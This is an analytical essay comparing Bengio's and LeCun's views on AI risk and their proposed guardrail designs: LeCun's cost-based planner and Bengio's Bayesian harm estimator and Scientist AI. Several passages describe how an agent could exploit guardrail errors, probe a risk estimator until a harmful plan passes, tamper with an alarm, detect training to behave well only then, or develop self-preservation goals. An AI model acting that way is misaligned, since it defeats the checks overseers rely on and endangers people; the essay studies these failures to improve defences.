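**Human-level AI is far off, and nobody knows what it will look like.** Bengio agreed that chatbots reasoned and planned worse than people. But AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, already planned better than people in that game. The missing breakthrough might therefore be to combine GPT-4's knowledge with AlphaGo's planning. He also pointed out that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place.

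The second point is stronger, because the harm from waiting does depend on when human-level AI arrives. Suppose new laws take eight years to put in place, and human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 20 years from now. If governments start at once, there is a 20% chance that the AI arrives before the laws. If they wait five years for a clearer picture, the chance rises to 53%. But if human-level AI is at least 15 years away, the five-year wait does no harm.

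Bengio also expected little warning, because an AI as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies working nonstop. They might get from human-level to far superhuman AI in months. LeCun expects a long series of small improvements, with time to fix each fault. By November 2026 there was some evidence of acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by the evaluation organisation METR, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Bengio had described AI speeding up research in this way, though his scenario involved much more than a doubling.

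Bengio answered the argument that companies will build only well-behaved AI by citing the oil companies again, and thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects. He added that when a risk is very uncertain, developers can easily persuade themselves that they will find a solution. At the time of the Munk debate, LeCun had argued that people just won't build an unsafe machine. Bengio had answered this in the FAQ by pointing to the first atomic bomb test, which physicists went ahead with in 1945 despite some uncertainty about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

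Designers can add safeguards, which Bengio described as a constraint *S*, an instruction in ordinary language about what the AI must not do while it pursues its main goal *G*. This works if the AI can easily achieve *G* while respecting every reading of *S*. Otherwise, the AI will tend to find a reading that satisfies the letter of *S* but not the spirit, as a team of lawyers might.

Suppose 1,000 plans satisfy the letter of the instruction and 10 of those break its spirit. If every plan achieves an easy goal and the AI picks one at random, it picks a harmful one 1% of the time. If the goal is so hard that only 12 plans achieve it, two honest ones and the 10 that exploit the loophole, the AI picks a harmful plan 83% of the time under the same instruction. So a constraint can pass many tests with easy goals and still fail with hard ones.

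LeCun could reply that he wants constraints built into a planning system, not instructions given in ordinary language to an opaque network. Bengio didn't discuss that design in the essay. He said only that nobody who told him not to worry could offer a method for reliably controlling even the systems of 2024.

Bengio gave two answers to the argument that good people's AI will beat bad people's AI. First, an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI will behave well, since it may have dangerous subgoals of its own. Second, an attacker can choose which weapon to use, including a biological one. He thought armies rarely use biological weapons mainly because a disease may come back and kill the people who released it, a risk that wouldn't deter a machine.

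LeCun called the risk of extinction negligible. Bengio cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. Such a survey shows that the worry is respectable but, as Bengio accepted, doesn't measure the risk itself.

### The off switch in a California bill

The two men also took opposite sides on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. It would also have required them to be able to shut their models down quickly, as with the off switch discussed in the 2019 thread.

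Bengio welcomed that requirement in a *Fortune* article, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (August 2024). He also signed the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) with Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They warned about companies developing agents that can take significant actions without human direction, and wrote that some catastrophic risks might emerge within years rather than decades.

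LeCun's objection was again about timing. When Hinton supported a letter from employees of AI companies, LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, according to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead". Inexperience is a poor explanation for Bengio's or Hinton's views.

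Bengio and colleagues had argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies shouldn't mind being accountable for them. That works for liability, since a company pays nothing for a disaster that never happens, but less well for testing and paperwork, which companies must pay for either way. The shutdown rule also had a large gap, because it applied only to models still under the developer's control. This exception made it possible for open-source developers to comply, but it meant that nobody would have needed a way to shut down copies other people had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

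### LeCun's missing design

Since 2019 LeCun has objected that the debate is premature, because nobody has even the start of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine. In May 2024 he replied to a departing OpenAI researcher who wanted urgent work on how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun wrote that people first need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports that he chose cats because they have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning.

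*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun making the same point with his turbojet comparison. Bengio used to hold almost exactly this view. He says in the FAQ that he, too, once doubted that anyone could have worked out aeroplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, but that AI was well past that stage because ChatGPT had over 100 million users.

ChatGPT probably changed Bengio's mind and not LeCun's mainly because Bengio saw LLMs as an early version of the dangerous machine, with a few parts missing, while LeCun saw them as a different kind of machine. In April 2023 LeCun said it showed "a lack of imagination" to suppose that future systems would follow the same blueprint, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*. He thought new ideas would make them much more controllable. If he is right that the blueprint will change, progress in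 LLMs is little evidence of when the dangerous machine will arrive.

In May 2025 LeCun was still certain that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying, "This is just not going to happen." At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he said that machines would surpass people in all areas "maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine". He was 65, so this still fits the "few decades" Bengio had attributed to him. In April 2026, Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reported that, in his best case, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it.

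In Delhi, LeCun pointed out that scientists who discover a new approach to AI have repeatedly predicted that a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years. They have been wrong "four or five times in the last 70 years", according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit*. This record is a good reason to doubt confident predictions, but not a strong reason to ignore them. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after five failures out of five, the next prediction has a one-in-seven chance of being right. Bengio would want governments to prepare for a chance that large. Most researchers, including Bengio, have also erred in the other direction by expecting abilities like ChatGPT's to take decades.

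### How do LeCun's claims look in late 2026?

In Delhi, LeCun called LLMs "mostly information retrieval systems", more efficient successors to libraries and search engines. That description is no longer tenable. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas. Since nobody had found the solution before, the model can't have retrieved it.

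LeCun's demand for a design is also out of date. In 2019 he wanted a visible path to autonomous systems with "non-trivial intelligence", and by late 2026 AI agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People are using these agents, so their safety is a practical question even if they are not the design he has in mind, and whether or not something better replaces them.

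LeCun's examples from the physical world have held up better. In Delhi, he asked why AI could win mathematics Olympiads when there were no domestic robots and no cars that could teach themselves to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. He also said there were no self-driving cars, although Waymo's driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities. The gap between AI's mathematical and physical abilities has since narrowed. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid. Google DeepMind announced the same month that a real humanoid had picked and packed car parts with 96% success. Neither system is close to being able to look after a house.

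How much this gap protects people depends on the danger. An AI doesn't need hands to break into computers or do AI research, and Bengio wrote in the FAQ that it could pay or persuade people to act for it. The gap matters more for extinction. In his 2024 essay, Bengio argued that a self-preserving AI would have a clear incentive to get rid of humanity once robots could do the physical work it needed. By the same reasoning, it would need people to keep the power stations running until then. Bengio didn't count on the gap lasting, because he expected AI to speed up robotics too.

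LeCun doesn't think current agents are safe. At Brown he said that almost none of them could predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". He worries that the agents companies are selling understand too little, while Bengio worries that they will become capable enough to escape control.

LeCun's view of the original argument seems not to have changed. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports him saying that AI will become smarter than people, but that the debate about existential risk confuses intelligence with dominance, as he and Zador wrote in 2019.

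### Motives

Each side has accused the other of being self-interested. In October 2023, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would suit them, and said that Hinton, Bengio and Russell were giving the lobbyists ammunition, according to The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* reported that he later allowed that some technology leaders were sincerely worried. Bengio wrote in 2024 that those who oppose regulation often have a financial or personal interest in racing ahead. LeCun worked for Meta at the time. Both men have also raised money based on views they already held. LeCun's new company has raised over $1 billion on the premise that LLMs are a dead end, and Bengio's nonprofit has won more than $200 million from Canada and Germany on the premise that AI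 agents are dangerous.

Bengio has accused himself of motivated reasoning. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to researchers that the news site Transformer published on 8 October 2026, he says he played down his colleagues' warnings for a long time because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He says he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing the work he loved.

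This is a little harsher than the record supports. In the 2019 thread, Bengio found it hard to deny that AI might one day foil attempts to control it, and he asked for more research. He took the argument seriously in public but didn't change his own work.

Bengio's admission that his feelings led him to discount the risks doesn't show that LeCun is making the same mistake, and feelings can also lead people to take the risks more seriously. In his April 2025 talk, Bengio said he hadn't taken the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. In 2023 he wrote that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking.

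## What guardrails does each man propose to build?

LeCun and Bengio have both complained that nobody knows how to build a safe and highly capable machine, and each has proposed a way to do it. LeCun wants to build guardrails into the machine's planning, as terms or constraints that its plans have to satisfy. Bengio wants a separate system, which only makes predictions, to check another AI's actions and block any that seem too likely to do harm.

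### How LeCun's machine would plan

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a machine made of six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts which states would follow from an action. A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. LeCun called the work a position paper and said others had already formulated almost all of its ideas.

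Suppose a cook asks a kitchen robot built this way to bring a knife. The robot would go through these steps:

1. Perception estimates where the robot, the knife and the people are.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of movements.
3. The world model predicts the state of the kitchen after each movement.
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the movements to lower the total, and the modules repeat steps 3 and 4 until the total stops falling.
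6. The robot makes the first movement or two, looks again and makes a new plan.

Engineers call this model-predictive control and have long used it to run machinery, with constraints such as a maximum pressure in a tank. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns its world model, and part of its cost function, from experience.

The cost has two parts. Designers write the *intrinsic cost*, which never changes. LeCun suggests, for example, that a low battery, extreme heat or handling dangerous tools would raise it, and joy in nearby humans would lower it. The *critic* is a network that learns to predict the future intrinsic cost, so the world model doesn't have to simulate everything far into the future. If the critic predicted a cost of 2 for a robot walking towards a hot stove, and the intrinsic cost a few seconds later was 9, training would raise its prediction for that situation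 towards 9.

Each part is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

cost of a state = (*u*₁ × *IC*₁ + *u*₂ × *IC*₂ + …) + (*v*₁ × *TC*₁ + *v*₂ × *TC*₂ + …)

Here each *IC* is a fixed intrinsic term and each *TC* is a term the critic has learned. The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v* to suit the task. A safety term that nobody can change still does nothing if the configurator gives it a weight of zero, so designers would also have to fix a minimum weight for it.

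LeCun wrote that the intrinsic cost must not be open to learning or outside modification, because the machine's behaviour might otherwise drift. In the 2019 thread he had said that people must be able to update a machine's objective whenever they see bad effects. The two statements are compatible if designers change the intrinsic cost only between versions of the machine. But then any mistake in a machine's intrinsic cost would remain until someone replaced the machine.

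The robot can also act faster, without planning. It uses a reactive policy that chooses actions directly from what the robot perceives, bypassing the world model and the cost function. The robot learns this policy by imitating its own earlier plans. Reactive actions are not checked against the guardrails before the robot takes them, so their safety depends on how well the policy copied plans that were checked.

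### Penalties and constraints

LeCun used the word "guardrail" in his later talks. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) divided the cost function into a task objective, which measures how far a plan's outcome is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which he described as immutable terms that ensure safety.

Let *T* be the task cost of a plan, *G*(*s*) the guardrail cost of a state *s*, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the states that the world model predicts. In the penalty form, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

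*T* + *λ* × (*G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ)),

where *λ* sets how heavily the guardrails count. In the constraint form, it looks for the actions that

minimise *T*, subject to *G*(*s*) = 0 in every predicted state.

Both penalties and constraints apply to every step of a plan, so a safe ending can't make up for danger along the way. The Harvard slides use penalties. By February 2026, LeCun was calling guardrails constraints, which better performance on the task can't outweigh.

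Strict constraints could stop a robot from acting at all. In a busy kitchen, every way of carrying a knife has some chance of hurting someone, so a planner that allowed no risk would find no acceptable plan. Designers would have to allow a small probability of harm, perhaps one in a million. LeCun's guardrail would then look much like Bengio's, except that it would be part of the system it restrains.

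For longer jobs, LeCun proposed planning at several levels. His example was a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level plans to reach the airport and catch a flight, the next plans to go down to the street and find a taxi, and the lowest controls the movements. Each level has its own guardrails. That makes sense because the levels plan in different detail. A plan to get to the airport, for example, doesn't include the pedestrians to avoid along the way. Somebody therefore has to decide which dangers each level should guard against.

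LeCun prefers this design to LLMs partly because he thinks they can't be controlled. In his slides, he argues that if each piece of text has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* pieces is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be correct only 37% of the time. But the formula applies only if errors are independent and a model can never recover from one. Current models often correct their own mistakes, which is one reason they can finish long programming jobs. The formula therefore doesn't show that LLMs are uncontrollable, though they may be for other reasons.

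### Submission and empathy

In August 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun wanted to hardwire AI systems so they could only work toward objectives people gave them, "subject to guardrails". The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy.

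LeCun also wanted many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes two of them: don't run people over, and don't swing your arm when people are nearby, especially if you're holding a kitchen knife. He compared all these objectives to the instincts that evolution gave animals. This fits his 2019 view that a machine has only the drives its makers choose, and adds a list of those he would choose.

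Submission is the most important item on the list because it could give a machine a reason to let people change its objective. LeCun did not explain in 2019 why a machine would allow this. If the penalty for refusing a human order is 1,000 and nothing else in the robot's job is worth that much, the robot should let people switch it off.

But designers would have to define submission and say whose orders count. If the penalty term measures disobeyed orders, the robot could lower it by avoiding people who might give orders or by persuading them to ask for easier things.

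Submission and empathy can also conflict. Suppose a nurse tells a robot to hold a crying child still for an injection. A penalty for nearby pain favours letting go, while a penalty for disobedience favours holding on. The same conflict arises if a thief orders the robot to restrain a shopkeeper, but then the robot should let go. No fixed pair of weights gets both cases right unless the robot also understands what the pain is for. Human empathy includes that understanding, but it is much harder to specify than a rule about knives.

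### What happens when the world model is wrong?

Suppose the designers have written a perfect rule about knives. The robot can go around the counter in 12 seconds or cut past its far end in 8, but a child is sitting on the floor there. The task cost is the time in seconds, and passing a person with a knife adds 1,000. The world model misclassifies the child as a bag of laundry, so it predicts that nobody will be near the knife.

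| Plan | Task cost | Predicted guardrail cost | Predicted total | True guardrail cost | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around the counter | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Cut past the end | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,008 |

The planner picks the harmful plan because 8 is less than 12. Raising the penalty to a million wouldn't help, since the predicted guardrail cost would still be zero. The constraint form wouldn't help either, because the plan satisfies the constraint in every predicted state. Unlike in the 2019 coffee example, where the designers failed to forbid something, here they forbade the right thing but the machine wrongly predicted that the plan would comply.

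Because a world model can't predict everything, LeCun's design has it produce several possible futures, and the planner can minimise either the average cost or the worst. If the model gives a 1% chance that the laundry is a child, the average cost of cutting past the counter is 8 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 18, so the robot goes around. It would do so at any chance above 0.4%. Worst-case planning is more cautious, but only if the child appears in at least one of the futures the model generates. If the model samples 20 futures and each has a 1% chance of including the child, there is an 82% chance that none does.

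Frequent replanning is a better protection in this case. After the first step the robot looks again, and it may see the child move. This works well when the robot can see a danger in time to avoid it, but less well when a machine sends an email or releases a program, because looking again can't undo the action.

The search for a good plan makes errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose there are 200 harmful shortcuts, each faster than any safe route, and the model has a 99% chance of correctly predicting the harm in each. If its errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that it misses at least one. The planner will then choose a missed shortcut over every safe route, without intending any harm, because it picks the plan with the lowest score.

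### The main criticism of LeCun's design

The most detailed criticism of the design is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He accepts that the architecture might lead to a machine people can control, but only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper gives a few sentences of suggestions for this and no code.

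LeCun listed hunger, pain and curiosity as possible terms in a machine's objective. Byrnes pointed out that some of these would create the problem that LeCun says machines won't have. If a robot is built to avoid a low battery and people might not recharge it, it has a reason to make sure it can recharge itself without asking. A built-in aversion to damage and an empty battery is close to the survival instinct that LeCun and Zador had said machines would lack.

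Removing those terms would help, but Byrnes thinks curiosity may be necessary for the machine to learn at all. He also expects ordinary goals, such as designing a better solar cell, to produce the same subgoals.

He then tried to write the empathy term himself. People could rate how happy the humans looked in each frame of video from the robot's cameras, and engineers could train a network to predict those ratings, freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. But a robot could then score very well by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. It might also learn to make films of happy people, then adjust the texture of the picture until the network gave extremely high scores to images no human would recognise as joyful.

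The frozen network may misjudge scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic may misjudge plans unlike anything the robot has tried. Byrnes argues that planning makes both failures more likely because it searches for plans with a low predicted cost, including those that score low only because they were misjudged. This worry has a technical basis in LeCun's paper, where the actor can use the gradient of the cost to find how to change each action to lower the predicted total. Researchers use the same kind of information to find tiny changes to a picture that make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon.

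A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost might be harder to fool because it would receive the world model's abstract description of a scene, not the raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce one of the problems, but he pointed out another: the world model's descriptions change as it keeps learning, while the intrinsic cost that takes them as input has to stay the same, so it could start to score them wrongly.

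LeCun doesn't seem to have answered Byrnes directly. Byrnes considered the natural defence that a paper sketching a whole architecture can't work out every module. He replied that if someone proposed to bioengineer a new intelligent species, whether it would care about people shouldn't be one detail among many. LeCun's general answer is the step-by-step testing he described at the Munk debate. That testing would probably catch a problem like the heroin example, but it's less clear that it would catch a scoring error that only a much better planner could find.

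### Bengio's committee of theories

Bengio's proposal starts from the possibility that the model is wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how a guardrail could limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They compared this to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, without knowing which one of them is right.

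The guardrail uses Bayes' rule to give each theory a weight proportional to how plausible the theory was at the start, multiplied by how well it has predicted the data since. Each theory gives a probability that the proposed action will do harm. The guardrail multiplies each theory's harm probability by its weight, adds up the results, and blocks the action if the total is above a threshold.

*AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the idea with an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. Imagine that the patch is for a hospital's computers, and that two theories fit the evidence. According to the first, with a weight of 0.95, the patch is routine and has a 0.001 chance of doing harm. According to the second, with a weight of 0.05, an old machine on the ward depends on the code that the patch removes, and the chance of harm is 0.4. The average is

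0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.00095 + 0.02 ≈ 0.021.

With a threshold of 0.01, the guardrail blocks the patch. Nearly all of the estimated risk comes from the theory that is probably false. A system that acted on the most likely theory alone would have estimated the risk at one in a thousand and gone ahead, as LeCun's robot did with the laundry.

More evidence can change the guardrail's decision. Suppose the hospital tests the patch on a spare computer, where an error should appear half the time if the second theory is true but only 5% of the time if the first is. After one test without an error, the average falls to about 0.012, which is still too high. After two, it is about 0.007, and the guardrail allows the patch. If the first test produces an error, the average rises to about 0.14.

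### Why listen to the most cautious theory?

The 2.1% average is a sensible estimate, but the actual risk is 0.1% if the first theory is true and 40% if the second is. With a threshold of 5%, the averaging guardrail would allow the patch. If the second theory turned out to be true, the hospital would have taken a 40% risk while believing that its guardrail kept every risk below 5%.

Bengio and colleagues wanted a guarantee about the true risk, so they also considered the theory that predicts the most harm. If one of the theories being considered is right, the true risk can't be higher than the highest estimate among them. But some theories are absurd, and a guardrail that accounted for all of them would block everything. They therefore looked for the most cautious theory that is still plausible.

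Their first method multiplies each theory's weight by its harm probability and picks the theory with the largest product. For the patch, the products are 0.00095 and 0.02, so the guardrail picks the second theory and uses its unweighted estimate of 0.4. Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough data, an estimate chosen this way will be at least as high as the true risk, provided that the true theory is among those considered and each observation is an independent sample from the same source. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an agent that changes the world as it acts doesn't produce independent samples.

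The second method drops the assumption about samples. It ranks theories by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it has kept. In the patch example, the second theory has a 0.05 share. If *α* is 0.01, the guardrail keeps that theory, estimates the risk at 0.4 and blocks the patch. If *α* is 0.1, the guardrail drops the theory, estimates the risk at 0.001 and allows the patch.

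Mathematics can guide that choice to some extent. If *α* is smaller than *δ* times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the estimate will never fall below the true risk. Suppose the true theory started with a weight of 0.1 and the hospital wants 95% confidence, so *δ* is 0.05. Then *α* must be below 0.005, and the guardrail blocks the patch. But if the theories describe the whole world, the true one's starting weight might be far less than one in a million. The *α* needed for the guarantee would then let in an enormous number of strange theories, and for almost any action, at least one of them would probably predict harm.

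### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a small simulated game. An agent could make up to 25 pulls, choosing among a machine's ten levers each time. Each lever gave a random reward, and the agent was given some features of each lever but had to learn which features led to high rewards. If a single reward exceeded a certain limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. Seeking high rewards was therefore dangerous, much as seeking profit can conflict with safety.

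They ran 10,000 games for each setting. The averaging guardrail prevented every explosion when its threshold was low. With a higher threshold, explosions were frequent, and the agent generally earned less than it did with a "cheating" guardrail that used the true theory. The cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on *α*. It rejected almost every lever when *α* was close to 0, so the agent rarely died and rarely earned much, but it rejected few when *α* was close to 1, and explosions were common.

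The test also showed that a threshold can look stricter than it is. Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk on each pull, because 25 pulls at that risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion. At 1% per pull, the chance would be 22%. If all its actions came close to the limit, an AI agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would need a threshold of about one in a million per action to keep the daily risk near 1%.

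This was a fair test of the mathematics, but a very easy one for the guardrail. There were only 1,024 possible theories, the true one was always among them, and the computer could calculate every weight. None of this is true for an AI agent working on the internet. Bengio and colleagues listed calculating the weights, finding a cautious theory and avoiding needless blocking as open problems.

### From a guardrail to Scientist AI

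In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and a larger group made the guardrail part of a wider plan. They proposed a Scientist AI that would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. People could use it for scientific research, as a guardrail on other AIs, and to help design more powerful AIs safely.

For this to work, the checker must not develop goals of its own, or it could approve harmful plans that suited it. The group suggested giving it a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens after it answers. They also suggested asking it about hypothetical situations. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, so a system trained to make its published forecasts come true would have a reason to start bank runs. Asking what would happen to the bank if nobody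 saw the forecast removes that reason.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest version of Bengio's proposal, which begins by changing the training data. An LLM learns from sentences as they stand, including those in which people lie, threaten or refuse to die. The new system would receive most sentences as reports of what somebody said. For example, "I won't let them switch me off" would become a statement that a character in a novel said this. The system could then learn that people and characters often want to survive without learning to talk or act as if it did.

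Next, the developers train a network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability that statements are true. It can answer immediately or average over possible explanations suggested by a second network. If the Predictor estimates that an action would raise the risk of harm too much compared with doing nothing, ordinary program code withholds the answer or blocks the action.

Comparing an action's risk with the risk of doing nothing is better than using a fixed threshold. If a patient has a 30% chance of dying without an operation and a 10% chance with it, a guardrail that blocks anything with a risk above 1% would forbid the operation, but one that measures the increase in risk would allow it. The paper makes this comparison using odds. If the hospital's risk is 0.1% without the patch and 2.1% with it, the patch multiplies the odds of harm by about 21, and the designers must decide whether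 that is too much.

Bengio and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To help a harmful plot, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way over many questions, not just make one random mistake, and nothing in training rewards such coordination. If a plot needed 30 wrong answers, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of arising by accident, the chance of all 30 would be one in 10³⁰. Real mistakes are often related, though. A single false belief about a chemical could produce all 30 wrong answers, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous patterns are rare.

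The proof is also narrower than the paper's title may suggest. It doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures safety against the best estimate the data supports, and that estimate could be wrong. The step that turns ordinary text into reports of who said what has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet.

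### LawZero's progress

LawZero has much more money than it did a year ago. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). This is a large sum for a nonprofit, but Amazon plans to spend several hundred times as much on AI and other infrastructure this year.

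LawZero's first product is supposed to be a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and may later offer a complete alternative to ChatGPT and Claude. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that a predictor without goals could soon improve the monitors that companies already place around agents they don't trust. He admitted that he could have explained better how his work fits into a world where people want agents.

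The published results are mostly theoretical. LawZero has also studied whether a network can detect that it is being trained from the random noise engineers add to its calculations. This matters for safety because a system that detected training could behave well only during training. In November 2026, LawZero was still building its Scientist AI and had not published a test showing that a large Predictor can stop a capable agent from doing harm.

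LeCun's side has done more to test how its system would perceive and plan, and less to test whether it would be safe. His 2024 slides report strong results for networks that learn to represent images, which would serve as the machine's perception. In 2025 he and his colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on video, and used it to plan how robot arms should pick up and move objects. The planner looked for movements that would make the scene match a picture of the goal, so the experiment tested the task cost but not the guardrails of submission and empathy, which remain a proposal.

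### Who decides what counts as harm?

In LeCun's design, engineers write the guardrails before they switch the machine on. For example, they might penalize the machine for swinging its arm near people. Anyone can read such a rule and dispute it. Each rule is easy to understand, but somebody has to think of every rule the machine needs.

Bengio wants people to describe harm in ordinary language and the guardrail to assign probabilities to what they might have meant. Suppose someone forbids an agent to "hurt" customers, and the agent proposes to publish their unpaid bills. The guardrail might assign a probability of 0.7 to the reading that only physical injury counts and 0.3 to the reading that humiliation counts too. If the plan is 90% likely to humiliate customers, the probability of harm averaged over both readings is 0.27. The guardrail blocks the plan if that exceeds its threshold, even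 though nobody wrote a rule about bills. This handles forgotten cases better than a list of rules does. People must still choose the description and the threshold, and the 2024 paper left open how to gather the data that would teach the system what harm is.

Bengio and colleagues also considered a harder version of the problem, in which an agent interferes with the evidence. Suppose a factory alarm records every gas leak. The theory that harm means a leak and the theory that harm means a recorded leak fit the data equally well until someone disconnects the alarm. A guardrail that used only the second theory would allow the agent to disconnect it. A guardrail that keeps both theories and follows the more cautious one would block this, provided that tampering counts as harmful under the first theory. LeCun's empathy term would face the same problem if it measured happiness through a camera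 that the robot could point at a film of happy people.

The designs also differ in how a mistake about the world leads to harm. LeCun's planner uses the same world model to find a good plan and to check that it is safe, so if the model mistakes the child for laundry, the shortcut looks both efficient and safe. With Bengio's guardrail, the agent and the checker would both have to make the mistake. If each misses the child 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. But if they learned from the same pictures, they may both mistake the child for laundry. LeCun could add a separate checker to his robot, and the two designs would work better together than either would alone.

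### Does Bengio's old objection apply to his own guardrail?

Bengio's guardrail is a learned judge, the kind of system he warned LeCun in 2019 not to use as an objective. That warning also applies to Bengio's guardrail, though less strongly than to LeCun's critic.

LeCun's planner minimizes predicted cost, so its search favors states whose cost the critic underestimates. An agent behind Bengio's guardrail gains nothing by lowering its estimated harm from 0.009 to 0.0001, because both are below the threshold. The guardrail approves or rejects each action and doesn't have to show the agent how to get a more favorable result.

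But an agent can learn a lot from a guardrail's approvals and rejections. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, and each plan has the same independent chance of approval. An agent that revises a harmful plan after every rejection then has a 95% chance of getting a version approved within 300 attempts. Training makes this worse if developers reward the agent for finishing tasks while the guardrail is running, because they also reward it for finding whatever the guardrail misses.

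The 2026 proof doesn't remove the danger that an agent will exploit an honest Predictor's mistakes. It concerns a Predictor that develops goals, and Bengio and colleagues left uncoordinated mistakes out of it. Such mistakes may be harmless when plans arrive at random, but an agent that searches for them can exploit them all.

Bengio is aware of this problem. The last open problem listed in the 2024 paper is how to make sure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". Operators could reduce the danger by limiting the agent's attempts. If they stopped it and called a person after three rejections, the agent in the example would have only about a 3% chance of getting a harmful plan through. They could also keep the guardrail out of the agent's training, so that the agent never practised against it. Both precautions take time and money, and companies would have to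 choose to take them.

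## Should an AI system have goals at all?

LeCun and Bengio argued directly about their two designs in February 2026. On the 18th, both gave keynotes at a research symposium during the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Bengio said that alignment problems are often side effects of current training methods, and he called for moving away from "goal-driven, human-imitative systems", according to DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* (2026). A machine-made summary of the recording, Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), reports that he compared his Scientist AI to the laws of physics. It would make predictions without regard to their consequences, and people would decide how to use the predictions.

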